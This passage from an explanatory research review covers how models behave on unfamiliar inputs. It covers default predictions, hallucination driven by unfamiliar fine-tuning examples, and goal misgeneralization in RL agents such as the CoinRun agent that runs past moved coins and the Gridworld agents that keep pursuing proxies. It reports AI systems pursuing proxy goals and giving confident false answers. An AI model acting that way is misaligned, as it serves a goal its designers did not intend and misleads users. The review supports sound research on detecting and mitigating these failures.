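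A more ordinary exception was a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Blurring the photographs moved its estimates towards the OCS, but adding specks of noise moved them away from it, towards higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, this was shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that merely accompanied the right answer in training. The network would still have been following a learned rule, and the noise would have added more of the texture that the rule responded to.

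These exceptions show that a network's response depends on how an input is unfamiliar. An input that lacks the features the network uses will tend to produce the default output, while one that contains a misleading feature can produce a confident answer for the wrong reason. Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet specify exactly when a network will revert to the OCS.

### Choosing a safer default

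A default answer can be harmless if designers choose a training objective that makes it cautious. Kang and colleagues tested this by allowing a model to abstain. A correct classification earned 1 point, an incorrect one lost 4, and abstaining earned 0.

They compared two supervised models. One learned to predict the reward for each option and then chose the option with the highest prediction. For ten equally common categories, the average reward for choosing any particular category is

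0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

The default prediction was therefore −3.5 for every category and 0 for abstaining, so a model that had reverted to it would abstain. The other model was an ordinary classifier, which learned only to identify the correct category. Abstaining was never the correct label in its training data, so its default prediction did not include abstaining.

On four image data sets, the models earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the images became less familiar, the reward predictor abstained more often, while the classifier almost never did, and the reward predictor's lead in reward over the classifier grew. Its reward was fairly close to that of a benchmark model whose designers had adjusted its confidence using the unfamiliar images.

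The experiment shows that two models with similar results on familiar data can behave very differently on unfamiliar data because they have different defaults. It does not prove that ordinary classifiers lack the information needed for caution. With these rewards, abstaining is best whenever confidence is below 80%, and a designer could add that rule to a well-calibrated classifier.

### Unfamiliar questions in fine-tuned language models

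A language model has already learned a great deal before fine-tuning, so its default answer may depend on more than the overall mix of answers in the fine-tuning data. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that it depends mainly on the fine-tuning examples whose content the model did not already know. The model has little basis for answering these correctly, but it can still reduce its loss by learning what kind of answer usually accompanies an unfamiliar question. After fine-tuning, it gives that kind of answer to other unfamiliar questions.

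They tested this on Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta with about 7 billion parameters. The tasks were MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and TriviaQA, which asks for short factual answers. Before fine-tuning, they gave the model a few examples of the task and measured how well it answered each question. They called a TriviaQA question unfamiliar if more than 6 of 12 sampled answers were wrong, and an MMLU question unfamiliar if the model gave the correct answer a probability below about 70%.

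In one version of the MMLU experiment, the correct answers to both familiar and unfamiliar questions in the fine-tuning data were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C, while the answers to familiar ones were still evenly spread. Both fine-tuned models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread and the second's approached half B and half C.

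Half the fine-tuning examples in each version were unfamiliar, so in the altered data B and C each made up 37.5% of all answers, and A and D each 12.5%. The predictions approached 50% each for B and C, rather than the 37.5% expected if the default reflected the whole fine-tuning set. This supports the claim that unfamiliar examples have a special influence.

On TriviaQA, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on different sets of answers:

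- With correct answers to every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the answer to every unfamiliar question, the model gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar.
- With the same number of "I don't know" replies assigned without regard to familiarity, the model used the reply about equally often for familiar and unfamiliar questions.

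"I don't know" appeared equally often in the last two sets, so the difference in their results must come from which questions it accompanied.

Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern with RL. They trained models with PPO, a common RL algorithm, and gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. On a four-option MMLU question, a random guess earns an average of

0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75

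The model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also earned −3, which made guessing the better choice, and increasingly abstained when abstaining earned 0. In these experiments, both supervised fine-tuning and RL produced a default that the researchers could predict from the training signal on unfamiliar examples. Supervised fine-tuning had already taught the RL models to abstain some of the time, so the result does not show that RL alone would have produced the same behaviour.

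The same effect can distort the scores that a reward model gives to answers during RL. If its unfamiliar training examples all have high scores, it tends to give high scores to unfamiliar statements, including false ones. Kang and colleagues reduced this problem by training a reward model on answers from the same pretrained model, whose unfamiliar statements were mostly false and so had low scores. In biographies written after RL with this reward model, 64% of the stated facts were true, compared with 53% with a standard reward model and 47% after supervised fine-tuning alone. For summaries of films and books, the figures were 80%, 54% and 45%. The standard reward model was trained on answers from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, so the new one may also have done better because its training data more closely matched the answers it scored.

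Later research supports parts of this account. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that accuracy on held-out questions rose to 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points as a model learned unfamiliar facts. Without those facts in the fine-tuning data, accuracy remained stable. This confirms that unfamiliar examples can cause errors, but the experiment measured the loss of existing knowledge, not whether wrong answers resemble the unfamiliar examples. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that models confidently gave wrong details about people absent from their training data. They were less confident than they were about people they had learned about, so a model's confidence can fall on unfamiliar inputs and still be too high to warn users.

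Kang and colleagues deliberately tested only questions that resembled the fine-tuning questions in style but required knowledge the model lacked. They note that models tend to give plausible but false answers to such questions, and nonsensical ones when a prompt is unlike anything in the fine-tuning data. Their results therefore explain plausible errors better than nonsensical ones. The results also don't show what happens when a question is partly familiar, as many real questions are.

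### From single predictions to sequences of actions

When a predictor reverts to a default output, this is a capability failure because the output no longer responds usefully to the input. But the output need not be erratic, and someone who knows the training data and loss function can often predict it. The claim that imitation-trained models break down is therefore partly right about these predictors, provided that "breaking down" includes repeatedly giving the same uninformative answer.

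A policy's predictions also affect its next inputs, as with the drifting car, but in the experiments on image classifiers, one answer does not change the next photograph. Kang and colleagues left imitation and RL in multi-step problems to future research.

The same default prediction can produce steady or erratic driving, depending on how the system converts probabilities into actions. Suppose a cloned driver learned from recordings in which the car went straight 70% of the time, turned left 20% and turned right 10%, and it reverts completely to those probabilities on an unfamiliar bend. If it always takes the most likely action, it will drive straight off the road. If it chooses at random according to the probabilities, it will weave, and the chance that it turns left ten times in a row is 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million.

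The steady driver, like the cloned driver that rear-ended a stopped car, might seem to have the goal "keep going". One could test this by blocking its path or pushing it off course and seeing whether it found another way forward. A single prediction isn't enough to test for this kind of competence.

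## Experiments on reinforcement-learning agents in procedurally generated games

In several games, RL agents kept their skills after researchers changed the game, but used them to pursue the wrong goal. These experiments are the main evidence that RL-trained models fail in this way, which is called goal misgeneralization. They show that it happens, but not how often, because the researchers designed most of the games to produce it. Games help distinguish this failure from a breakdown because an agent has to take many actions in a row, so an observer can see whether it still gets past obstacles.

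### Procedural generation

In procedural generation, a program builds each level of a game from random choices, so an agent can train on thousands of different levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 simple, procedurally generated video games. The levels vary in layout, background and the positions of objects. The agent receives an image of 64 by 64 pixels and chooses among 15 actions. Agents trained on only a few levels tended to memorize them.

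Langosco and colleagues adapted three Procgen games and usually trained each agent on 100,000 levels. Procgen's designers test agents on new levels of the same kind. Langosco and colleagues instead kept one feature, such as the coin's position, fixed during training and changed it for the test.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" argues that goal misgeneralization requires a proxy goal and training varied enough for the agent's skills to carry over to new situations. An agent is more likely to learn the proxy if the proxy is easier to recognize than the intended goal, or if the agent achieves it more often.

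### CoinRun

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of the level and must get past saws, moving enemies and chasms. Langosco and colleagues found that when the coin was moved, their agent generally ran past it. They then trained more agents with the coin at a random position in some of the levels. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels made the agents much better at pursuing it, and larger shares helped more, so the network was able to learn to seek the coin.

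Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different RL algorithm and averaged the results over ten training runs. Their agents also ran to the end of the level. But when the training coins lay anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, the agents learned to collect coins wherever the coins appeared.

An agent that runs to the end of a level will touch some coins by accident. To find out how many, Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, and the agent's score hardly changed. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that their agent missed the visible coin less often than an agent that could not see it would have, so the coin may have had some influence. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a *CoinRun* agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and it got the coin in 59.1% of them. A crude policy that always moved right, with random jumps,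 got it in 55.5%. The trained agent had also learned to avoid hazards, which could explain the small difference. An average score can therefore hide the failure, since an agent can ignore the coin and still collect it more than half the time.

Langosco and colleagues also counted capability failures, in which the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level. They counted these on levels like those in training but counted goal misgeneralization on levels with moved coins, so comparing the two rates cannot establish which failure was more common after the change. Some agents may well have got stuck in the changed levels. Armstrong and colleagues show one where their agent stayed on the left, away from the monsters, and reached neither the coin nor the end.

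Moving the coin also changes little about the skills the agent needs, because the obstacles, controls and view stay the same. An agent that could jump over a saw in training should still be able to do so. So although the experiment is a good way to test which goal the agent learned, it provides only weak evidence about whether RL agents remain capable in unfamiliar situations.

### Mazes, colours and shapes

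Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent on a maze game in which a mouse looks for cheese. The original game places the cheese at random, but they always put it in the upper right corner during training, then moved it. The agent went to the corner and ignored the cheese.

They then trained agents with the cheese at random positions within a region around that corner. As the region grew, the agents found cheese elsewhere more often, but they still relied on location until the region was quite large. Going to the corner no longer earned full reward in those training levels, so a proxy can persist even when it fits the reward imperfectly.

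A second maze experiment tested whether an agent pursued colour or shape. During training, the goal was a yellow diagonal line at a random position. In the test, the agent chose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding cases where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. It still navigated well, apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner. Whether this is a failure depends on what the designers wanted, since pursuing yellow objects and pursuing lines had earned the same reward in training.

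Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated why the agent chose the gem. They found that shrinking the game's image to the agent's 64 by 64 pixels made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time, so in some trials the agent may have gone to the gem because it could not see the line. They then built a simpler maze where both objects were always visible, and most agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

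The preference seems to depend on how computers store colour. They split an image into red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel alone. If it uses the green channel, it will ignore a red line but may pursue a green one. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line over the yellow gem. An observer who saw only this test might have concluded that those agents were following shape.

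Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. Some agents preferred the green line and others the yellow gem, although most remained competent. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random. The goal an agent learns can therefore depend on chance as well as on the reward and the training method.

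Changing colours in the same game that had produced goal misgeneralization also caused capability failures in some RL agents. When a blue line replaced the red one, some agents took far longer to reach either object. In another experiment with 512 agents, one did worse than random movement whenever both objects were lines in a single colour channel. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of test to colours and shapes absent from training.

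### Keys and chests

In the third game, the proxy (collecting keys) is a step towards the intended goal (opening chests). The agent moves through a maze collecting keys, each of which opens one chest, and it earns reward only for opening chests. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test, Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, so half the keys were useless.

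The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, which delayed its reward and earned nothing extra. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it had learned to collect as many keys as possible while occasionally visiting chests. Keys would have been the easier goal to learn because the agent came across them more often than it opened chests.

Sometimes the agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it was carrying. This behaviour is consistent with the goal of collecting keys, but it is also incompetent because the agent could never reach the icons. A single episode can therefore involve both a wrong goal and a failure of perception.

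### What the actor and the critic had learned

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with PPO, which links an actor network that chooses actions to a critic network that predicts how much reward will follow from a given situation. PPO makes an action more likely when its result is better than the critic predicted. In CoinRun, the actor and critic learned different proxies.

The researchers compared the critic's predictions for 950 images from different parts of levels, with and without a coin. The predictions were much higher near the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the critic highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

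The next experiment tested the actor by making the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and continued to the right. An agent with the goal of reaching the wall should have stopped there or come back to it. In a typical run, the critic's prediction was highest just before the agent went through. The actor's behaviour therefore fits the goal of moving right, while the critic's predictions fit the goal of reaching the wall.

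In training, moving right always brought the agent to the wall, so the two proxies led to the same place. The result means that correcting the critic might not be enough to correct the agent's behaviour. It also shows why a single test cannot identify a goal. Moving the coin ruled out "get the coin", but separating two of the remaining possibilities required the test with the permeable wall.

The CoinRun agent adjusts its jumps to new arrangements of obstacles and still reaches the end, so it does more than repeat one action. Even so, "move right" may look like a simple habit, similar to the steady driver's "keep going". Whether the agent counts as goal-directed depends on how one compares the description of its behavior as a habit with the description of it as pursuit of a goal.

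### The agents-and-devices test

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) proposed the comparison between agents and devices that Langosco and colleagues use in their definition. A thermostat fits both descriptions about equally well, because the goal "keep the room near 20 degrees" is about as simple as the rule "if it is colder than 20 degrees, turn on the heating".

For the agent description, the probability of a path, p_agt(τ), averages over many possible goals. For each goal, it assumes a system that usually takes one of the best available actions but sometimes makes a mistake. For the device description, p_dev(τ) averages over many possible rules. In Orseau and colleagues' experiments, a rule chooses the next move from the last move and whatever is directly ahead. If the two descriptions are equally plausible beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

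P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / [p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)]

Langosco and colleagues applied the test to four kinds of path in a 20-by-20 grid. They report negative log-likelihoods, −ln p(τ), so a lower number means a description fits better.

| Behaviour | −ln p_agt(τ) | −ln p_dev(τ) | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
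| Wanders at random unless it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The second row is goal misgeneralization. The values 30 and 14.1 differ by 15.9, so the path is about 8 million (e^15.9) times more likely under the agent description. The policy also earns little reward because the goal has moved, so it meets both parts of Langosco and colleagues' definition.

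The third row is a capability failure. The device description fits better by 3, which makes the path about 20 times likelier under it, so the probability that the policy is an agent is about 1/21, or 5%. The table gives 6.7% because 72 and 69 are rounded. The device description also fits poorly, since its score of 69 is about what guessing 50 moves with four options each would give (50 × ln 4). The policy counts as a device because no goal explains its wandering, even though no simple rule explains it either.

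The test separated the two failures correctly, but these were easy cases because the paths came from scripts rather than trained agents. One script took the shortest route to the old position to represent goal misgeneralization, and the other moved at random to represent capability failure. A trained agent might go part of the way to a wrong goal and then get stuck.

The answer also depends on which goals and rules the test includes. Suppose a system moves ten steps in a straight line to the right-hand edge of an open grid with 400 possible goals. The chance of picking the right goal is 1/400, and the chance of ten correct moves, averaged over all possible error rates, is 1/11, so p_agt(τ) is about 1/4,400. A device needs only the rule "if the way ahead is clear, continue right", and Orseau and colleagues' formula gives a p_dev(τ) of 1/286, about 15 times higher. The same system would count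 as an agent if it took efficient routes to that square from many starting points, around many obstacles. A short path towards a wrong goal may therefore fail the test because it contains too little behaviour to judge.

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and that choosing a sensible set of goals is hard. They did not apply the calculation to their CoinRun, maze or key-collecting agents, so the claim that those agents were goal-directed rests on their observed behaviour. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues had also tested the method only in small gridworlds, and tries a related approach in more complex environments.

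### The agent that followed a misleading partner

The sphere-visiting agent that followed an "anti-expert" is stronger evidence in one respect, because nobody designed the experiment to produce a wrong goal. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) explain in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* that the behaviour appeared in earlier research on whether agents could learn from one another.

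In that research, the correct order of the spheres changed from one episode to the next. The agent could discover it by trial and error, but following the expert bot was quicker. The bot sometimes disappeared partway through an episode, so the agent also learned to remember the order. It received no reward for following the bot. The anti-expert stayed throughout the test, but once the agent began to lose points, it could have stopped following the anti-expert and explored for itself.

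In addition to RL, the agent was trained to predict the bot's relative position. This may have made the bot easier to follow, so the experiment cannot show that the reward alone produced the wrong goal.

Unlike Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, Shah and colleagues' definition requires the model to be capable of the intended task in the new situation. Suppose a maze agent goes to a yellow gem because it cannot see the red line it was meant to find. The agent acts efficiently towards a goal and earns no reward, so Langosco and colleagues would count this as goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues would count it as a capability failure if a little tuning could not teach the agent to find the line.

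This condition is hard to check without tuning the model. In their examples, Shah and colleagues instead rely on skills the model visibly retains. The sphere-visiting agent still moved well through a world full of obstacles, which shows it could reach the spheres. It is less clear that the agent could have worked out a new order by itself, because in training it usually had a reliable bot to follow.

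### Wrong goals without a change to the rules

In two of Shah and colleagues' other examples, the agent's own actions create an unfamiliar situation. In Monster Gridworld, the agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 each time a monster catches it. It can pick up shields, and each shield destroys one monster. The best strategy is to collect shields until the monsters are gone, then collect apples.

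Shah and colleagues trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. After 25 steps, the agent had often destroyed all the monsters, but it kept collecting shields, which were now useless, and got fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. Its behaviour was somewhere between the intended strategy and always preferring shields. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did about as well as those trained on 200-step episodes.

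In Tree Gridworld, the agent earns 1 point for each tree it chops down. New trees appear more slowly when fewer are left, and hardly at all when none are. The agent learns continually, with no separate test phase. At first it was so bad at chopping that any improvement raised its reward. Once it became skilful, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time, and only later learned to leave some standing. In a version where no new trees could grow once all were gone, it never recovered.

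Shah and colleagues interpret this as pursuit of the goal "chop trees as fast as possible". Alternatively, the agent may not yet have learned how trees grow back. It clearly could still chop trees, but its behaviour alone does not show whether it had the wrong goal or a poor understanding of the consequences.

Shah and colleagues write that they deliberately designed many of their examples to display goal misgeneralization, so the examples show little about how likely it is in practice. To estimate this likelihood, they suggest changing many features that were fixed in training and counting how often the model pursues a wrong goal. Games in which a proxy is known to fit the reward cannot provide this estimate.

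### Minimax regret as a remedy

In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of training levels helped because the researchers knew which feature to vary. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied a method that searches for useful training levels automatically in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). They call a level "distinguishing" if a policy can pursue the proxy goal perfectly and still do badly at the intended goal, as in a maze where the cheese is away from its usual corner.

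Standard RL maximizes the average reward over the training levels, so a policy loses little by failing in rare levels. Suppose a share α of the training levels distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, and rewards are scaled so that the total for each level is between 0 and 1. Ignoring the intended goal in those levels then lowers the average reward by at most α. Training is never perfect, so suppose also that it can stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, at least one of those policies pursues the proxy and does badly when distinguishing levels become common.

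For example, suppose that 1% of training levels are distinguishing and that training can stop once a policy's average is within 0.02 of the best possible. A policy that follows the proxy loses at most 0.01 on average in training, so training can stop there. If 90% of levels are distinguishing in deployment, and the policy loses more than 0.5 on each of them, it loses more than 0.45 on average. The theorem shows that such a policy is possible, but not that training will find it.

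Their remedy uses regret, the difference between the best possible result in a level and the policy's own result. If V(π, θ) is the expected reward of policy π in level θ, then

regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Minimax regret training looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across all levels. It can be seen as a game in which an adversary chooses the levels where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible reward. If the policy ignores the cheese, the adversary chooses mazes with the cheese away from the corner, and training on them rewards the policy for seeking the cheese. An adversary that chose the levels with the lowest reward could fill the training with mazes that no policy can solve. Those mazes have zero regret, so a regret-based adversary gains nothing by choosing them.

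If the agent can observe everything relevant about a level, some policy can perform optimally, with zero regret, in every level. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum therefore has regret of at most ε in every level. This guarantees that its average regret is at most ε in any mixture of those levels, however common the distinguishing levels are.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three mazes based on those of Langosco and colleagues. The cheese was usually in a corner in one maze and on a dish in another, where going to the dish was the proxy. The third maze had keys and chests. With ordinary random sampling, agents pursued the proxy until levels that distinguished it from the intended goal made up about 10% of training in the corner and key mazes, and about 1% in the dish maze. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

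The regret-based methods keep a store of levels with high estimated regret and train on them repeatedly. One of them, ACCEL, also edits stored levels to make similar ones. In the corner maze, every regret-based method produced agents that sought the cheese when only 1% of levels were distinguishing. When given the exact best score for each level, ACCEL worked in all three mazes at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001%.

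Exact best scores are rarely available outside simple games, so a more realistic version estimates the best score from the highest one the agent has achieved so far. In the key maze, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary random sampling. The agent seldom did well by chance in levels with few chests, so the method underestimated how much better the agent could have done. The methods also could not find distinguishing levels when training contained none, unless ACCEL's edits could create some.

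The theorem has similar limits. It assumes that the adversary can reach the relevant levels during training, that the reward in those levels is correct, and that the best policy can identify which level it is in. The guarantee does not cover situations outside the range of possible training levels.

These experiments directly tested whether agents remained competent after the change, which the counts in CoinRun did not. The researchers scored each agent on the proxy in levels that distinguished it from the intended goal, although they had never trained the agent on that score. Agents that did badly at the intended goal did well on the proxy, so most of their poor results came from pursuing the wrong goal. But the researchers had made the proxy easy to learn in the dish maze by including six copies of the dish's position in the agent's input and only one of the cheese's.

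Armstrong and colleagues had a person choose the agent's goal. Their algorithm used images from new CoinRun levels to generate two possible rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. After the person chose the coin, further training raised the agent's success rate from 59.1% to 71.7%. The algorithm is proprietary, and the result covers one game with two clear alternatives.

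### The missing imitation-trained control

None of these game experiments compared the RL agent with an imitator trained on the same task, so they cannot show that RL causes goal misgeneralization more often than imitation does. Recordings of play are also consistent with more than one goal, so an agent trained to imitate them might run past the moved coin too. Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in a language model trained without RL, but on an unrelated task.

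A direct test in CoinRun would need an expert that collects the coin wherever it is. Researchers could record that expert only on levels with the coin at the end, then train a clone on the recordings and an RL agent on the same levels. Both would use the same network and need to be equally successful before the coin is moved. The researchers would then move the coin and count how often each agent got it, reached the end without it, or died or got stuck on the way.

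If the clone got stuck while the RL agent ran to the end, that would support the common view. If both ran to the end, the training levels would explain the behavior better than the training method. The choice of expert matters because a clone of Langosco and colleagues' original agent could run past the coin just by copying that agent accurately.

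## Whether RL agents choose consistently among unfamiliar objects

When RL agents choose between unfamiliar objects in a maze, a single ranking of the objects predicts most of their choices, although the agents do not pursue most of the objects at all. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Jason Brown and Edward Young tested each of their agents on hundreds of pairs of objects, so their results do not depend on a few striking cases. The experiments with coins and cheese each tested the intended goal against a proxy that the researchers had picked in advance.

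### The mazes and the agents

Each maze is an 8-by-8 grid in which each square has a 20% chance of being a wall. In the basic version, the maze contains one object. The agent sees an image of the maze and moves one square at a time. It gets 1 point for reaching the object and loses 0.1 for every other step, so shorter routes score higher. The episode ends when the agent reaches the object or after 200 steps.

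The training objects came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). Brown and Young trained a separate agent to find each of the 12 combinations, using PPO for 3 million steps. They then copied each agent eight times and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on one of the red or black objects. Their main analysis of preferences covers the resulting 108 agents (12 one-stage and 96 two-stage).

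For the test, the researchers added a new colour (green) and two new shapes (circle and hollow diamond), which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if either. None of the 108 agents had seen two objects in one maze before, so their training had never rewarded choosing one object over another. For a one-stage agent, only 23 of the 276 pairs included the object it had trained on.

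### One score for each object

The test gives each object a single score s and assumes that an agent which goes to one of two objects chooses A over B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time, A's score is about 1 higher than B's. If it also chooses B over C 73% of the time, A's score is about 2 higher than C's, so the agent should choose A over C about 88% of the time. If it chose A over C only half the time, no set of scores would fit all three results.

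If the fit is good, 24 scores can replace 276 separate probabilities, which meets the requirement that a goal describe behaviour more briefly than a list would. Brown and Young call such behaviour "coherent", and it counts as goal-consistent here.

Elo chess ratings use the same formula, which requires more than a consistent order. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, showed that Elo can misrank players even when their results contain no cycles. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. The order is A, B, C, but B wins more often overall and gets the highest score, so the scores wrongly predict that B will usually beat A. A poor fit would therefore not prove that an agent's choices were inconsistent.

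To test the scores, Brown and Young divided each agent's 276 pairs into four groups and predicted the choices in each group from scores fitted to the other three. They correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure is an average over about 298 agents, including 190 whose training mazes also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward.

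The scores also predicted how often an agent would choose each object, with an average error of 9 percentage points. Predicting an even split for every pair would have given an average error of about 21 points.

### What the accuracy figure leaves out

The 89.73% figure excludes near-ties, in which the agent preferred one object by less than 10 percentage points. It also counts only the direction of each preference, so if the scores predict that an agent will choose A 60% of the time and the agent chooses A 99% of the time, the prediction counts as correct.

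The more important omission is the episodes in which the agent reached neither object. If an agent reaches A in 6 episodes, B in 2 and neither in the other 92, it chose A in 75% of the 8 episodes that count. The scores can therefore predict its preference correctly even though it usually reached neither object. To measure how strongly agents pursued objects, Brown and Young included "neither" as an extra competitor with a score of zero. Objects scored below zero on average, so agents were typically more likely to reach neither object than to reach a given one.

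The accuracy figure therefore does not measure how often the agents stayed competent. An agent that reaches neither object might be ignoring both, avoiding both or stuck in a corner, and the recorded outcomes don't show which. Getting stuck would clearly be a capability failure, but ignoring or avoiding the objects may not be, since an agent trained to find a red cross has no reason to approach a green circle.

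Some of the wrong predictions may be due to chance. If an agent reaches an object in only 10 of 100 episodes, a split of 6 to 4 counts as a preference of 20 percentage points. An agent with no preference would produce a split at least that uneven about three-quarters of the time.

Others may reflect real cycles, in which an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) introduces a stricter test for these. If A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A should beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. In the 73% example, A needs to beat C only 73% of the time, not 88%, but every model that adds independent random noise to a single ranking must satisfy this rule. Seven language models chose between jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of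 isotopes. In nearly every combination of model and task, they violated the rule more than such noise could explain.

Maze agents may be more consistent than this. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to find a white line, and their list of unusual cases includes only one agent with cyclic preferences, among cyan, yellow and purple lines. That agent's preferences were so close to even that the researchers attributed the cycle to chance.

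Agents can also step on an object by accident, which makes a strong preference look weaker than it is. Ramanauskas and Şimşek treated 80% as a full preference in their smaller mazes because an agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time. Such accidents should be less common in an 8-by-8 maze, but they would still lower the measured preference.

### How training shapes the preferences

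To find out which features the agents pursued, Brown and Young averaged the scores of all objects that shared a colour or a shape. Shape usually mattered more than colour. The cross had the strongest influence. Black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to other red objects, but the one trained on a red diamond was an exception to the usual pattern, preferring red objects and showing little preference for diamonds.

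They attribute the influence of shape to convolutional networks, which earlier research found to favour shape. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the agents that chose a yellow gem over a red line also had convolutional networks and learned through PPO. The two sets of mazes differ in their colours and in how the objects are drawn, and either difference could matter.

Preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses. Brown and Young found the same pattern across the two-stage agents when they compared them with agents whose first object lacked the feature being tested. If a designer meant the second goal to replace the first, goal misgeneralization could arise this way.

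When the two training objects shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and left it with a weaker preference for the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross had a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross. This is probably because the agent already pursued red objects, so it could find the red cross without learning much about its shape. Reversing the training order of two such objects could change the agent's final preferences considerably, but order had little effect when the objects had nothing in common.

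Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed. Changing the seed alone can reverse a maze agent's preference, so their results for single agents are less reliable than their averages over many training sequences.

### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, called latent policy gradients, simulates training on a model with 10 adjustable numbers in place of the 4.8 million in the agent's network. It works as follows:

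1. Describe each object by its colour and shape, which gives ten possible features.
2. Use a matrix S to convert the ten adjustable numbers, w, into a value for each feature. An object's value v is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape.
3. Give "neither" a value of 0, and predict that an agent facing A and B will reach A with probability e^(v_A) / (e^(v_A) + e^(v_B) + 1).
4. Simulate training by changing w in 100 small steps that increase p + τh(p). Here p is the predicted chance of reaching the training object, and h(p) measures how uncertain the outcome is. The constant τ stops p from approaching 100%.
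5. For a second stage, repeat step 4 with the new object, starting from the values of w that the first stage produced.
6. Compare the predictions with the real agents' choices, and adjust S, τ and the starting value of w to reduce the difference.

Step 6 fits 57 numbers in total, and all 298 agents share them.

Without a distractor, the simulated training stops changing w once the training object's value reaches 1/τ. With the fitted τ of 0.698, this value is about 1.43, which corresponds to an 81% chance of reaching the object when it is alone in the maze. Features that the network learns more easily receive a larger share of any increase in value. The fitted learning rates were 8.9 for the cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for the diamond. The higher rate for red than for the diamond fits the finding that the agent trained on a red diamond mainly pursued red objects.

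A simplified calculation shows how the method reproduces the effects of two-stage training. It uses these learning rates, starts every value at zero and leaves out the influence of one feature on another.

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.48 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.01 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
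| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.01 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

Training on the red diamond gives the red cross a value of 0.80 because both are red. The second stage adds only the remaining 0.63, divided between red and the cross shape. The cross shape therefore ends at 0.42 instead of 0.95, while the diamond shape keeps its value because the second stage includes no diamonds.

### How well the predictions work

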